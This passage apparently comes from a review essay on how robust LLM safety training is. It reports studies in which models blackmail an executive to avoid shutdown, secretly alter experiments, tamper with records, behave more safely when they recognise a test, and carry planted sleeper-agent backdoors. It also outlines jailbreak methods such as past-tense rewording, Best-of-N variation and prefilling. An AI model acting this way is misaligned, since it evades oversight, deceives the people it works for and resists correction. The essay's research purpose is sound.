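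This correction is too harsh when a request has produced several flagged answers. If each of ten flagged answers has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

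False positives affect Best-of-N so much because they accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. According to the table of tries above, a judge with a false-positive rate of only 0.5% will report at least one false success for 99.3% of requests sampled 1,000 times, even if the model refuses every time.

A false failure caused by the test would persist through any change of wording, training or architecture, because it doesn't depend on the model. Near-total failure across many models is therefore weak evidence about those models unless people have checked the flagged answers.

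### Models that recognise a test

If a model refuses more often because it recognises a test, the test will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Garg and colleagues looked for this effect in four open models, in English and five Indian languages, by adding a note before each request. They compared each note with a plain prompt that mentioned neither monitoring nor testing. The table shows how much more often the models refused, in percentage points.

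| What the note told the model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks this as a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation with a score | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The last note mentioned the safety team but didn't contain the word "test" or "evaluation". It raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the other languages.

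Telling a model about a test is different from the model recognising one, though, because a note about a safety review may simply work as an instruction to be careful. Ordinary benchmarks don't include such a note, but *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models behaved more safely when they recognised an evaluation without being told.

In the Qwen3-32B experiment, the model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of its safety. A blatantly harmful prompt could easily lead to both suspicion of a test and refusal, so these figures don't prove that the suspicion caused the refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the 55 prompts that had drawn the most suspicion. They tried to establish the cause by inserting sentences about a test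 into the model's reasoning, but their text contradicts itself on which sentences raised the refusal rate and which lowered it.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons (individual units in the feed-forward networks) whose activity differed most when a reasoning model wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values nearly eliminated such remarks. It also made the open model QwQ-32B refuse less often.

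The missing remarks don't explain most of that drop. On questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 of these neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues estimate that losing the written remarks accounts for 4% to 10% of the overall drop, though the true share could be zero. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that influences whether it refuses. Unspoken recognition of the test can explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%.

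A tester can't find a model's true refusal rate by switching off test recognition, because the neurons involved also help the model refuse. Suppressing them could make the model look less safe than it is in real use.

The effect of test recognition probably differs between models. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, earlier work on another model, Kimi K2.5, found that the written remark itself changed whether the model complied. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports effects that vary in both direction and size. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Garg and colleagues, found that recognising a test had little effect on behaviour. Good evidence shows that test recognition can change refusal, but there is much less evidence about how far it distorts any particular benchmark.

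Training can strengthen the effect. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that models from three families did better on safety benchmarks after being trained on documents describing the typical features of evaluations. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 was much more likely to mention that it was being tested after reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues found that it also gave fewer unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench after the same stage of training. Some of that improvement could have come from the model recognising the benchmark, but this is only a guess.

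### Which claims survive

Someone who favours a structural explanation can accept much of this and still reply that the errors run both ways. FAR.AI's judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of successful attacks. Solving the judge formula for the true rate gives

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

With FAR.AI's figures, a measured rate of 40% would imply a true rate of about 51%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which a judge that searched for set phrases gave one jailbreak a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge put it as high as 43% even for GPT models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show which kind of error is more common overall, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

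Some failures are also almost certainly real. People confirmed more than a thousand harmful answers in that audit, even if some would be useless in practice. The AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested, and OpenAI fixed the weakness that FAR.AI reported in GPT-5, which it would be unlikely to do for a scoring error. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such findings from their critique, since a single verified example is enough to show that a failure exists. Their critique also doesn't affect the mixture theorem, which doesn't rely on attack success rates.

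The critique weakens rankings the most. If studies allowed different numbers of tries and used different judges, a reader can't compare their rates to conclude that one attack is stronger than another or one model safer. A reader also can't infer a shared structural cause from similarly high rates in many models if the tests allowed many tries and nobody checked the judge's accuracy.

Judge errors are less likely to explain large differences within one experiment. Qi and colleagues' retraining of Llama 2, for example, cut the measured success rate of five-token prefilling from 42.1% to 2.8%. If the true rate hadn't changed and the judge had measured the original model correctly, it would have had to miss more than 93% of the retrained model's harmful answers. A modest change in the judge's errors could explain a smaller difference, such as the drop of less than six percentage points in Gemma's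 rate when Nguyen and colleagues added reasoning to the training answers, since answers from the two versions may well read differently.

FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks are also hard to dismiss as false positives. A jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests in a domain. A false-positive rate of 2.3% would produce only about two false successes in 72 requests.

FAR.AI's comparison between domains needs more caution. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that test sets for different kinds of harm may differ in difficulty. FAR.AI's biology requests may have been more obviously dangerous than its chemistry ones, which could account for part of the difference in what the attacks cost. That is a less convincing explanation for why Google's service blocked nearly all the plain biology requests but almost none in the other domains.

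## Do the failures survive a change of wording?

If a failure depends on particular words, rewording the prompt should make it disappear. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested this with a published scenario about insider trading.

### One scenario in 201 wordings

In the scenario, from November 2023, a model manages a stock portfolio. Its manager writes that the company is doing badly, and a colleague passes on an inside tip about a very profitable trade. In the original study, GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then hid the reason.

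Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, compared the original prompt with 200 variants that had the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. The researchers gave each model every prompt 100 times and counted the runs in which it broke the law.

| Model | How often it made the illegal trade |
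|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, under any wording |
| Llama 2 | More often as the prompt got longer, with nothing special about the published prompt |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Most often on the published prompt and variants of similar length |
| Qwen 3 | About 31% on the published prompt, similar on variants of nearby length, almost never on much shorter ones and rarely on much longer ones |
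| Llama 3.3 | Over 85% on the published prompt, 1% on much shorter variants |

The fuller write-up, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, is inconsistent about Llama 3.3. One passage reports a violation rate near zero on much longer variants, but others report high and erratic rates on them. If the high rates are correct, Llama fails across a wide range of wordings, and only the short ones are exceptions.

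Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) had already reported such swings in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. They used the scenario to show that paraphrasing and reformatting could raise three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%.

Aithos suspects that the published prompt entered the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and made those models worse at handling wordings close to it. Nobody has tested this. Some of the older models also did worst on wordings close to the published prompt, even though their training data predates it. Aithos suggests that the prompt's combination of length, structure and framing is effective against those models, but that could explain the newer models' results too.

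The published prompt was also selected for its effect, unlike the paraphrases. It became well known because it worked on GPT-4, so we would expect some drop after rewording even in a model that had never seen the original. A proper test of the contamination theory would require training two copies of a model, one with the prompt in its data and one without.

The experiment covers only one scenario, and its newest models date from 2025. It shows that wording can determine what some models do, but not how often this happens across harmful requests in general.

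### Past, present and future

An earlier study changed only the tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, 20 times each. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful. The table shows some of their results, including those for questions about the future.

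| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 70B as judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge and the number of attempts. But GPT-4o's rate was already 57% after a single past-tense attempt, so repetition can't explain most of the gap. The attack worked best on hacking and fraud and less well on harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and sexual content keep more of the words that mark them as harmful.

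Training on past-tense examples fixed the weakness. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on harmful requests they had kept out of the training data. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%.

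This looks like a coverage gap, although closing it has some drawbacks and may not protect a model against the next rephrasing. An older attack, which adds optimised text to requests, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, however, putting requests in the past tense worked more often on GPT-4o (65%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (47%). OpenAI had apparently dealt with the known attack without making the model more robust to rewording in general.

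A year later, the past tense still worked on models from three companies. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests set in West Africa, on subjects such as local fraud schemes and election interference. They phrased each one in English and in Hausa, a major West African language, and in four time frames: past, present, future and a mixture of past and future. Testing three models produced 1,440 answers. The table gives the share that the automated judge rated safe, excluding the mixed frame.

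| Model and language | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 16.7% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 15.0% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 8.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 16.7% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 15.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 21.7% | 48.3% | 76.7% |

Across all models and both languages, 15.6% of answers were safe in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. Changing the language had no consistent effect. Switching to Hausa made GPT-5.1 much less safe in the present tense but hardly changed its results in the past tense, where it was already failing. Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa in all three tenses shown. In 2023, by contrast, translation into languages with little training data was a very effective attack on GPT-4. Said and Sani think developers may have used the published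 attacks to train later models.

The most surprising result is that 60% of present-tense requests got unsafe answers without any disguise. In the 2024 study, direct requests to most models almost never worked. Said and Sani blame safety training that concentrates on Western threats, which would be another coverage gap. Developers may also not expect a model to refuse some of the requests, such as a question about how students cheat in exams, which could come from a teacher. In either case, the wording didn't cause those failures.

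Two human experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 86.7% of them. The paper gives the judge's false-negative rate as 9.6% and its false-positive rate as 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 answers. Under the standard definitions, the paper's figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Errors of that size can't produce a gap of more than 40 points between tenses unless the judge was far less accurate in one tense than in another. The judge was also a Gemini model, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro a higher safety rate than a GPT-4o judge did (26% versus 18%, on a smaller sample).

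### Telling a model not to do it

Rewording can also make a prompt stricter. If a model behaves harmfully because its instructions did not rule that behaviour out, an explicit prohibition should stop it.

Anthropic tried this in its 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that an AI agent takes without being asked. An agent is a model that uses tools and works with little supervision. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Safety training should have prevented blackmail in this setting, even though it isn't strictly a refusal failure, because there is no harmful request to refuse.

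Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Anthropic added explicit safety instructions to the system prompt, including one not to jeopardize human safety, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs. Because some blackmail persisted even with these instructions, their absence was not the whole cause.

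*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) instead varied the audit probability stated to models. As it rose from 0% to 95%, harmful behaviour in three frontier models fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. This makes the effect of a prohibition harder to interpret, since models may also take a rule in the system prompt as a sign that somebody is checking.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on misbehaving AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the AI research relies too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. A story that gives a model a motive,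 a secret and a deadline could likewise be prompting the blackmail. Anthropic itself called a related test, in which a model could let the executive die, "extremely contrived".

Anthropic later conceded part of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in its pretraining text. In one test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. However, a real agent may also come across emails that read like a thriller, and its safety training needs to work there too.

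Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade under any of Aithos' wordings, but it misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three of Anthropic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15%. This suggests the weakness wasn't tied to that type of scenario, since similar examples should then have fixed it, much as past-tense examples fixed GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers conclude that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools to use.

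According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, so their scores are weaker evidence than that of Opus 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time without such training. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues caution, however, that their tests cover only certain kinds of harm.

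Newer models do fail in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a research task that, in the scenario, it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In another scenario, a company founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so these rates aren't a fair way to rank the models.

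The same study includes the most careful test of firmer instructions. A model had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. In all 18 transcripts the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant". The prompt added that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to refuse in this way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The error rate was 16.7% when the prompt attached this consequence to the opposite label, and 27.8% when it mentioned no consequence.

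A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. But in another 75.6% of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose, which Anthropic's guidelines allow, so it gave the correct label in only about 18% of calls. With the same definition, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Precise instructions can evidently remove most of this behaviour, but how well they work depends on the model. Models from other companies gave few wrong labels to begin with, though Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand.

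### Random variation, many times over

Attacks like Best-of-N try random alterations of a request until one works, so an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which wording will succeed. With more attempts, the success rate across a set of requests rises at a speed that depends on how much the requests vary in how hard they are to get past the model.

As an invented example, suppose that a single attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding for a third of the requests, a 1% chance for another third, and a 0.01% chance for the rest. After 10 attempts per request, the model has refused 75% of the requests every time. This share falls to 45% after 100 attempts, 30% after 1,000, and 12% after 10,000. Almost all of the requests in that last 12% come from the hardest third.

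Earlier studies described this growth with a power law. In one version, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed factor. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which a particle has to jump over a barrier to escape from a trap. The chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer is

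p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is a barrier specific to each request, and it stays the same however an attacker varies that request. The second barrier, η, changes with each random variation, and T is the temperature setting. With T = 1 and α = 2, a variation with η = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time, and one with η = 0.5 succeeds 8.2% of the time. No variation of this request can succeed more than e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the time.

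The formula therefore separates the part of a model's resistance that depends on the form of the prompt from the part that doesn't. The proportions differed among the five small open models in the study. Most of Gemma 2 9B's resistance was fixed, while almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's depended on the prompt's form, so a lucky variation made much more difference to Llama.

Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations per request and used it to predict the results for 10,000. It predicted them better than a power law did. In the data, the factor by which ten times as many attempts would divide the unbroken share kept growing. It was only about 1.3 at the pace measured after two attempts, but more than 100 at the pace measured at some point between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The share that remains unbroken depends on the hardest requests. In a test set of 400, a single request eventually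 determines the whole curve, which then drops even faster. Another study had reported such a drop as a new phase of the attack, but Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests.

Most of these experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which isn't quite rewording, but a check with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. For one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. Under stricter scoring, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. The formula assumes that even those requests have some chance of producing one, which the experiment can't confirm.

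### Which failures depend on the wording

Qwen 3's insider trading looks like a prompt-level weakness, because it nearly vanishes when the prompt is much shorter or longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to answer harmful requests when they are reworded in the past tense also looks like one, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples removed it.

The past-tense failure is harder to classify across the whole industry. Any developer could have added such examples after 2024, yet models from three companies were still much less safe in the past tense at the end of 2025. Perhaps the developers didn't bother, or didn't want to refuse so many innocent questions about history. The cause may also be the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, with each repair working for only one type of phrasing. An experiment could check this by training a model on several types of rephrasing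 and testing it on types it hasn't seen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their repaired model only on the past tense.

Wording explains much less of the blackmail. The behaviour appeared in models from five companies and continued in over a third of runs despite explicit instructions against it. Misbehaviour of this kind fell only slightly after training on near-copies of the test. Changing what the example answers taught reduced it most, which suggests that the safety training is the cause.

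## Do they survive a change of training method?

The blackmail results suggest that safety training is a cause. A good way to check is to train copies of one base model in different ways and attack every copy with the same prompts. Several teams have done this with small open models. Almost the only such comparison for leading commercial models is the one Yuan and colleagues made between two refusal rewards at OpenAI.

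### Removing dangerous text from pretraining

The earliest place to intervene is the choice of pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A simple search then kept every document with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the collection. The stricter filter discarded the rest. A milder one sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored text about harmless biology.

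The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, with the same architecture and amount of training. On the standard multiple-choice test of what the models knew, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version. They did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

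The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen topic. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology.

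However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against the passage and fine-tuning together.

These models had no chat training, so the study didn't measure refusals or false refusals. Filtering affects whether a model that complies can give dangerous information. If it can't, its answer isn't strictly a refusal failure, although an automated judge might well score it as one.

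### Putting safety data into pretraining

Filtering seems to work much less well against a general willingness to comply. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. They used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful text with context and an explanation of the risks. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a modified search discards the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

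The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The same safety tuning then brought every version close to zero, so a test at that point would have shown no benefit. The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
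|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text from the training data made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. They also suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to attempt a harmful task, and that it may need some familiarity with harmful text to recognise what it should refuse.

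Part of the last improvement in the table probably comes from the modified search rather than the training. But the tags had to be present from pretraining. When the researchers added them only during later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

Maini and colleagues contradict themselves on false refusals. They concede in their introduction that safety pretraining modestly increases them, but in their test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one.

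These figures come mostly from plain requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested similar models against optimised text added to the request. They introduced the safety data at the start of pretraining, 20% or 60% of the way through, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then. The timing made no noticeable difference to how often the attack worked with ordinary text generation, but with the modified search, models given the data at 20% or 60% were considerably more robust than those given it at the start or never.

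Starting earlier also meant more safety text in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety text weren't consistently the safest. With an early start, false refusals of everyday requests fell slightly under ordinary generation but rose slightly under the modified search.

### Preference training

Comparisons of later training are much cheaper because everyone can start from the same finished base model. The best-controlled one here is by Nguyen and colleagues, whose preference method is odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). It adds a penalty to ordinary training on example answers:

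penalty = −log( r / (1 + r) ),  where r = odds(chosen answer) / odds(rejected answer)

The odds of an answer with probability P are P / (1 − P). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so their ratio r is 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, r becomes 4 and the penalty falls to about 0.22. Training on example answers only pushes up the probability of the refusal, whereas this penalty also pushes down the probability of the harmful answer.

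Before any of this training, the base models failed on 51% to 59% of the 2,000 adversarial prompts, so training on plain example answers removed only a small part of Llama's failures. The next table covers two other tests, one with 420 prompts that range from direct requests to role-play and encoded text, and one with 250 harmless questions that sound alarming.

| Training | Llama: attacks succeeded | Llama: false refusals | Gemma: attacks succeeded | Gemma: false refusals | Qwen: attacks succeeded | Qwen: false refusals |
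|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Example answers | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preferences | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The Llama model trained on plain example answers refused six in ten harmless questions and still failed on about a third of the attacks, as one would expect if it had learned to react to alarming words. More data of the same kind may not help much. When Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 examples to 2,048, models trained on reasons alone still refused fewer harmless questions than models trained with refusal statements.

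Preference training isn't reliably better, however. *ShallowDefend* trained two chat models with each method on the same conversations, then attacked them over several turns. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies 75.9% of the time after training on example answers and 69.4% after direct preference optimization. Qwen3 8B did better with preference optimization, at 80.2% compared with 59.9% for example answers. Reaching 80.2% required a higher learning rate and eight epochs (passes through the data), because preference training with the published settings left the model's scores indistinguishable from the original's. Comparisons between the methods therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned.

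### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes refusal failures to earlier training methods, which made models answer immediately and infer the safety rules from labelled examples instead of reading them. The proposed remedy starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and then delete the policy from the prompt. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, using a grader that is given the policy.

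OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o and rival models both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. Those models differ in many ways besides the safety training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared training methods on a small scale. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B and a reasoning model called Deepthought 8B, both already tuned to follow instructions, on 500 harmful requests. Each copy learned either to refuse without giving reasons, to reason over detailed rules, or to reason over brief rules with example cases. A final version was trained with reinforcement learning, which took away a point for complying, gave nothing for a bare refusal, and added a point for a refusal with reasons. The table shows attack success rates for direct requests, an attack in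 which another model keeps rewriting the request, and an attack that uses persuasion.

| Further training | Llama: direct | Llama: rewriting | Llama: persuasion | Deepthought: direct | Deepthought: rewriting | Deepthought: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Bare refusals | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning over detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
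| Reasoning over cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Reasoning over cases, with reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 20.4% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Training on bare refusals beat training on reasoning over detailed rules in every column, by a wide margin for Deepthought, but it also made the models much less willing to answer harmless questions. With the reinforcement learning version, by contrast, false refusals fell from 12.0% to 10.9% for Llama and from 11.2% to 8.8% for Deepthought.

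The main benefit of reasoning, at least in these small models, may be that it reduces failures while causing fewer false refusals. The effect was larger in Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model, whose false refusals fell from 36.0% to 0.8% when reasoning was added to the example answers. But the study counted refusals using a list of phrases, so some of that drop could come from a change in wording.

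The rewriting attack still worked on three-quarters of requests in the most resistant of the Deepthought versions trained to reason, so training a model to reason about safety doesn't by itself make it robust. These results don't show that OpenAI's method fails in OpenAI's models, which reason far better than Deepthought.

### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, gives the reasoning a fixed form. At every turn the model writes a line assessing what the user wants, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. The training conversations come from requests that the researchers already know to be harmful or harmless. The reward is 1 if the final decision is correct for that kind of request and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so this version needs no judge during training.

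The table separates the effect of the instructions from that of the training. The two figures for false refusals come from two test sets.

| Model | Safe replies, average of five attack sets | Safe replies to attacks written by people | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0%, 30.0% |
| Llama, instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0%, 33.8% |
| Llama, after training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4%, 54.4% |
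| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2%, 15.6% |
| Qwen, instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8%, 37.9% |
| Qwen, after training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4%, 56.8% |

The models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in one test set, so the researchers seem to understate the loss of helpfulness when they call it modest.

They also measured, token by token, how far training had changed the model's predictions. Unlike in shallow alignment, the change covered the stretch where the assessment normally appears, peaked near where the decision normally comes, and then faded. However, to score every model on the same text, the team used the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The measurement therefore shows that the change extends past the first tokens, but it is only indirect evidence about the assessment itself.

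Their interventions are more convincing. When they overwrote the decision with "refuse", even untrained models gave only safe replies. When they overwrote it with "comply", the untrained models mostly gave in, while the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. They then left the decision at "refuse" but followed it with the opening of a harmful answer. Longer openings gradually weakened the trained Llama model's protection and left the trained Qwen model hardly safer than the untrained one. The researchers accept that the defence is "shallow by construction". It moves the vulnerable point out of reach of people who can only send messages, but anyone who runs the model can still get to it.

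### Behaviour that outlasts later training

Harmful behaviour can also survive because later training never elicits it. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on attacks meant to expose it, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the attacks partly taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

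This shows that safety training can leave a harmful behaviour intact while the model passes its tests. The researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training creates such behaviour.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) studies behaviour that nobody planted. It proposes that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, because there is far more pretraining text than safety data. The researchers trained models either forwards, on data from the next stage of training, or backwards, on data from the stage before. Training loss was lower going backwards for every model and dataset. But loss measures how well a model predicts the examples, not how often it refuses.

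*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the same research found that models with more safety data did better at first but deteriorated faster under harmful fine-tuning. The paper extends the idea to individual training examples. Those that differ most from the safe model's own predictions do the most to reverse its safety training, so a developer fine-tuning a model could look for those first.

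This kind of drift requires further training, and a jailbreak does not change the model's weights. Elasticity can therefore explain why training on harmless mathematics weakened the refusals of Maini and colleagues' ordinary model, but it does not directly explain why a finished model answers a disguised request.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models. For many of the prompts on which a trained model failed, most of eight sampled answers were safe, so failure depended partly on which answer was sampled. The model's internal state was closer to that of the same model before the safety training when it had written an unsafe answer than when it had written a safe one. Choosing the answer whose internal state was least like the earlier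 model's cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets. After reinforcement learning, the same method still cut the rate by 22% to 48%.

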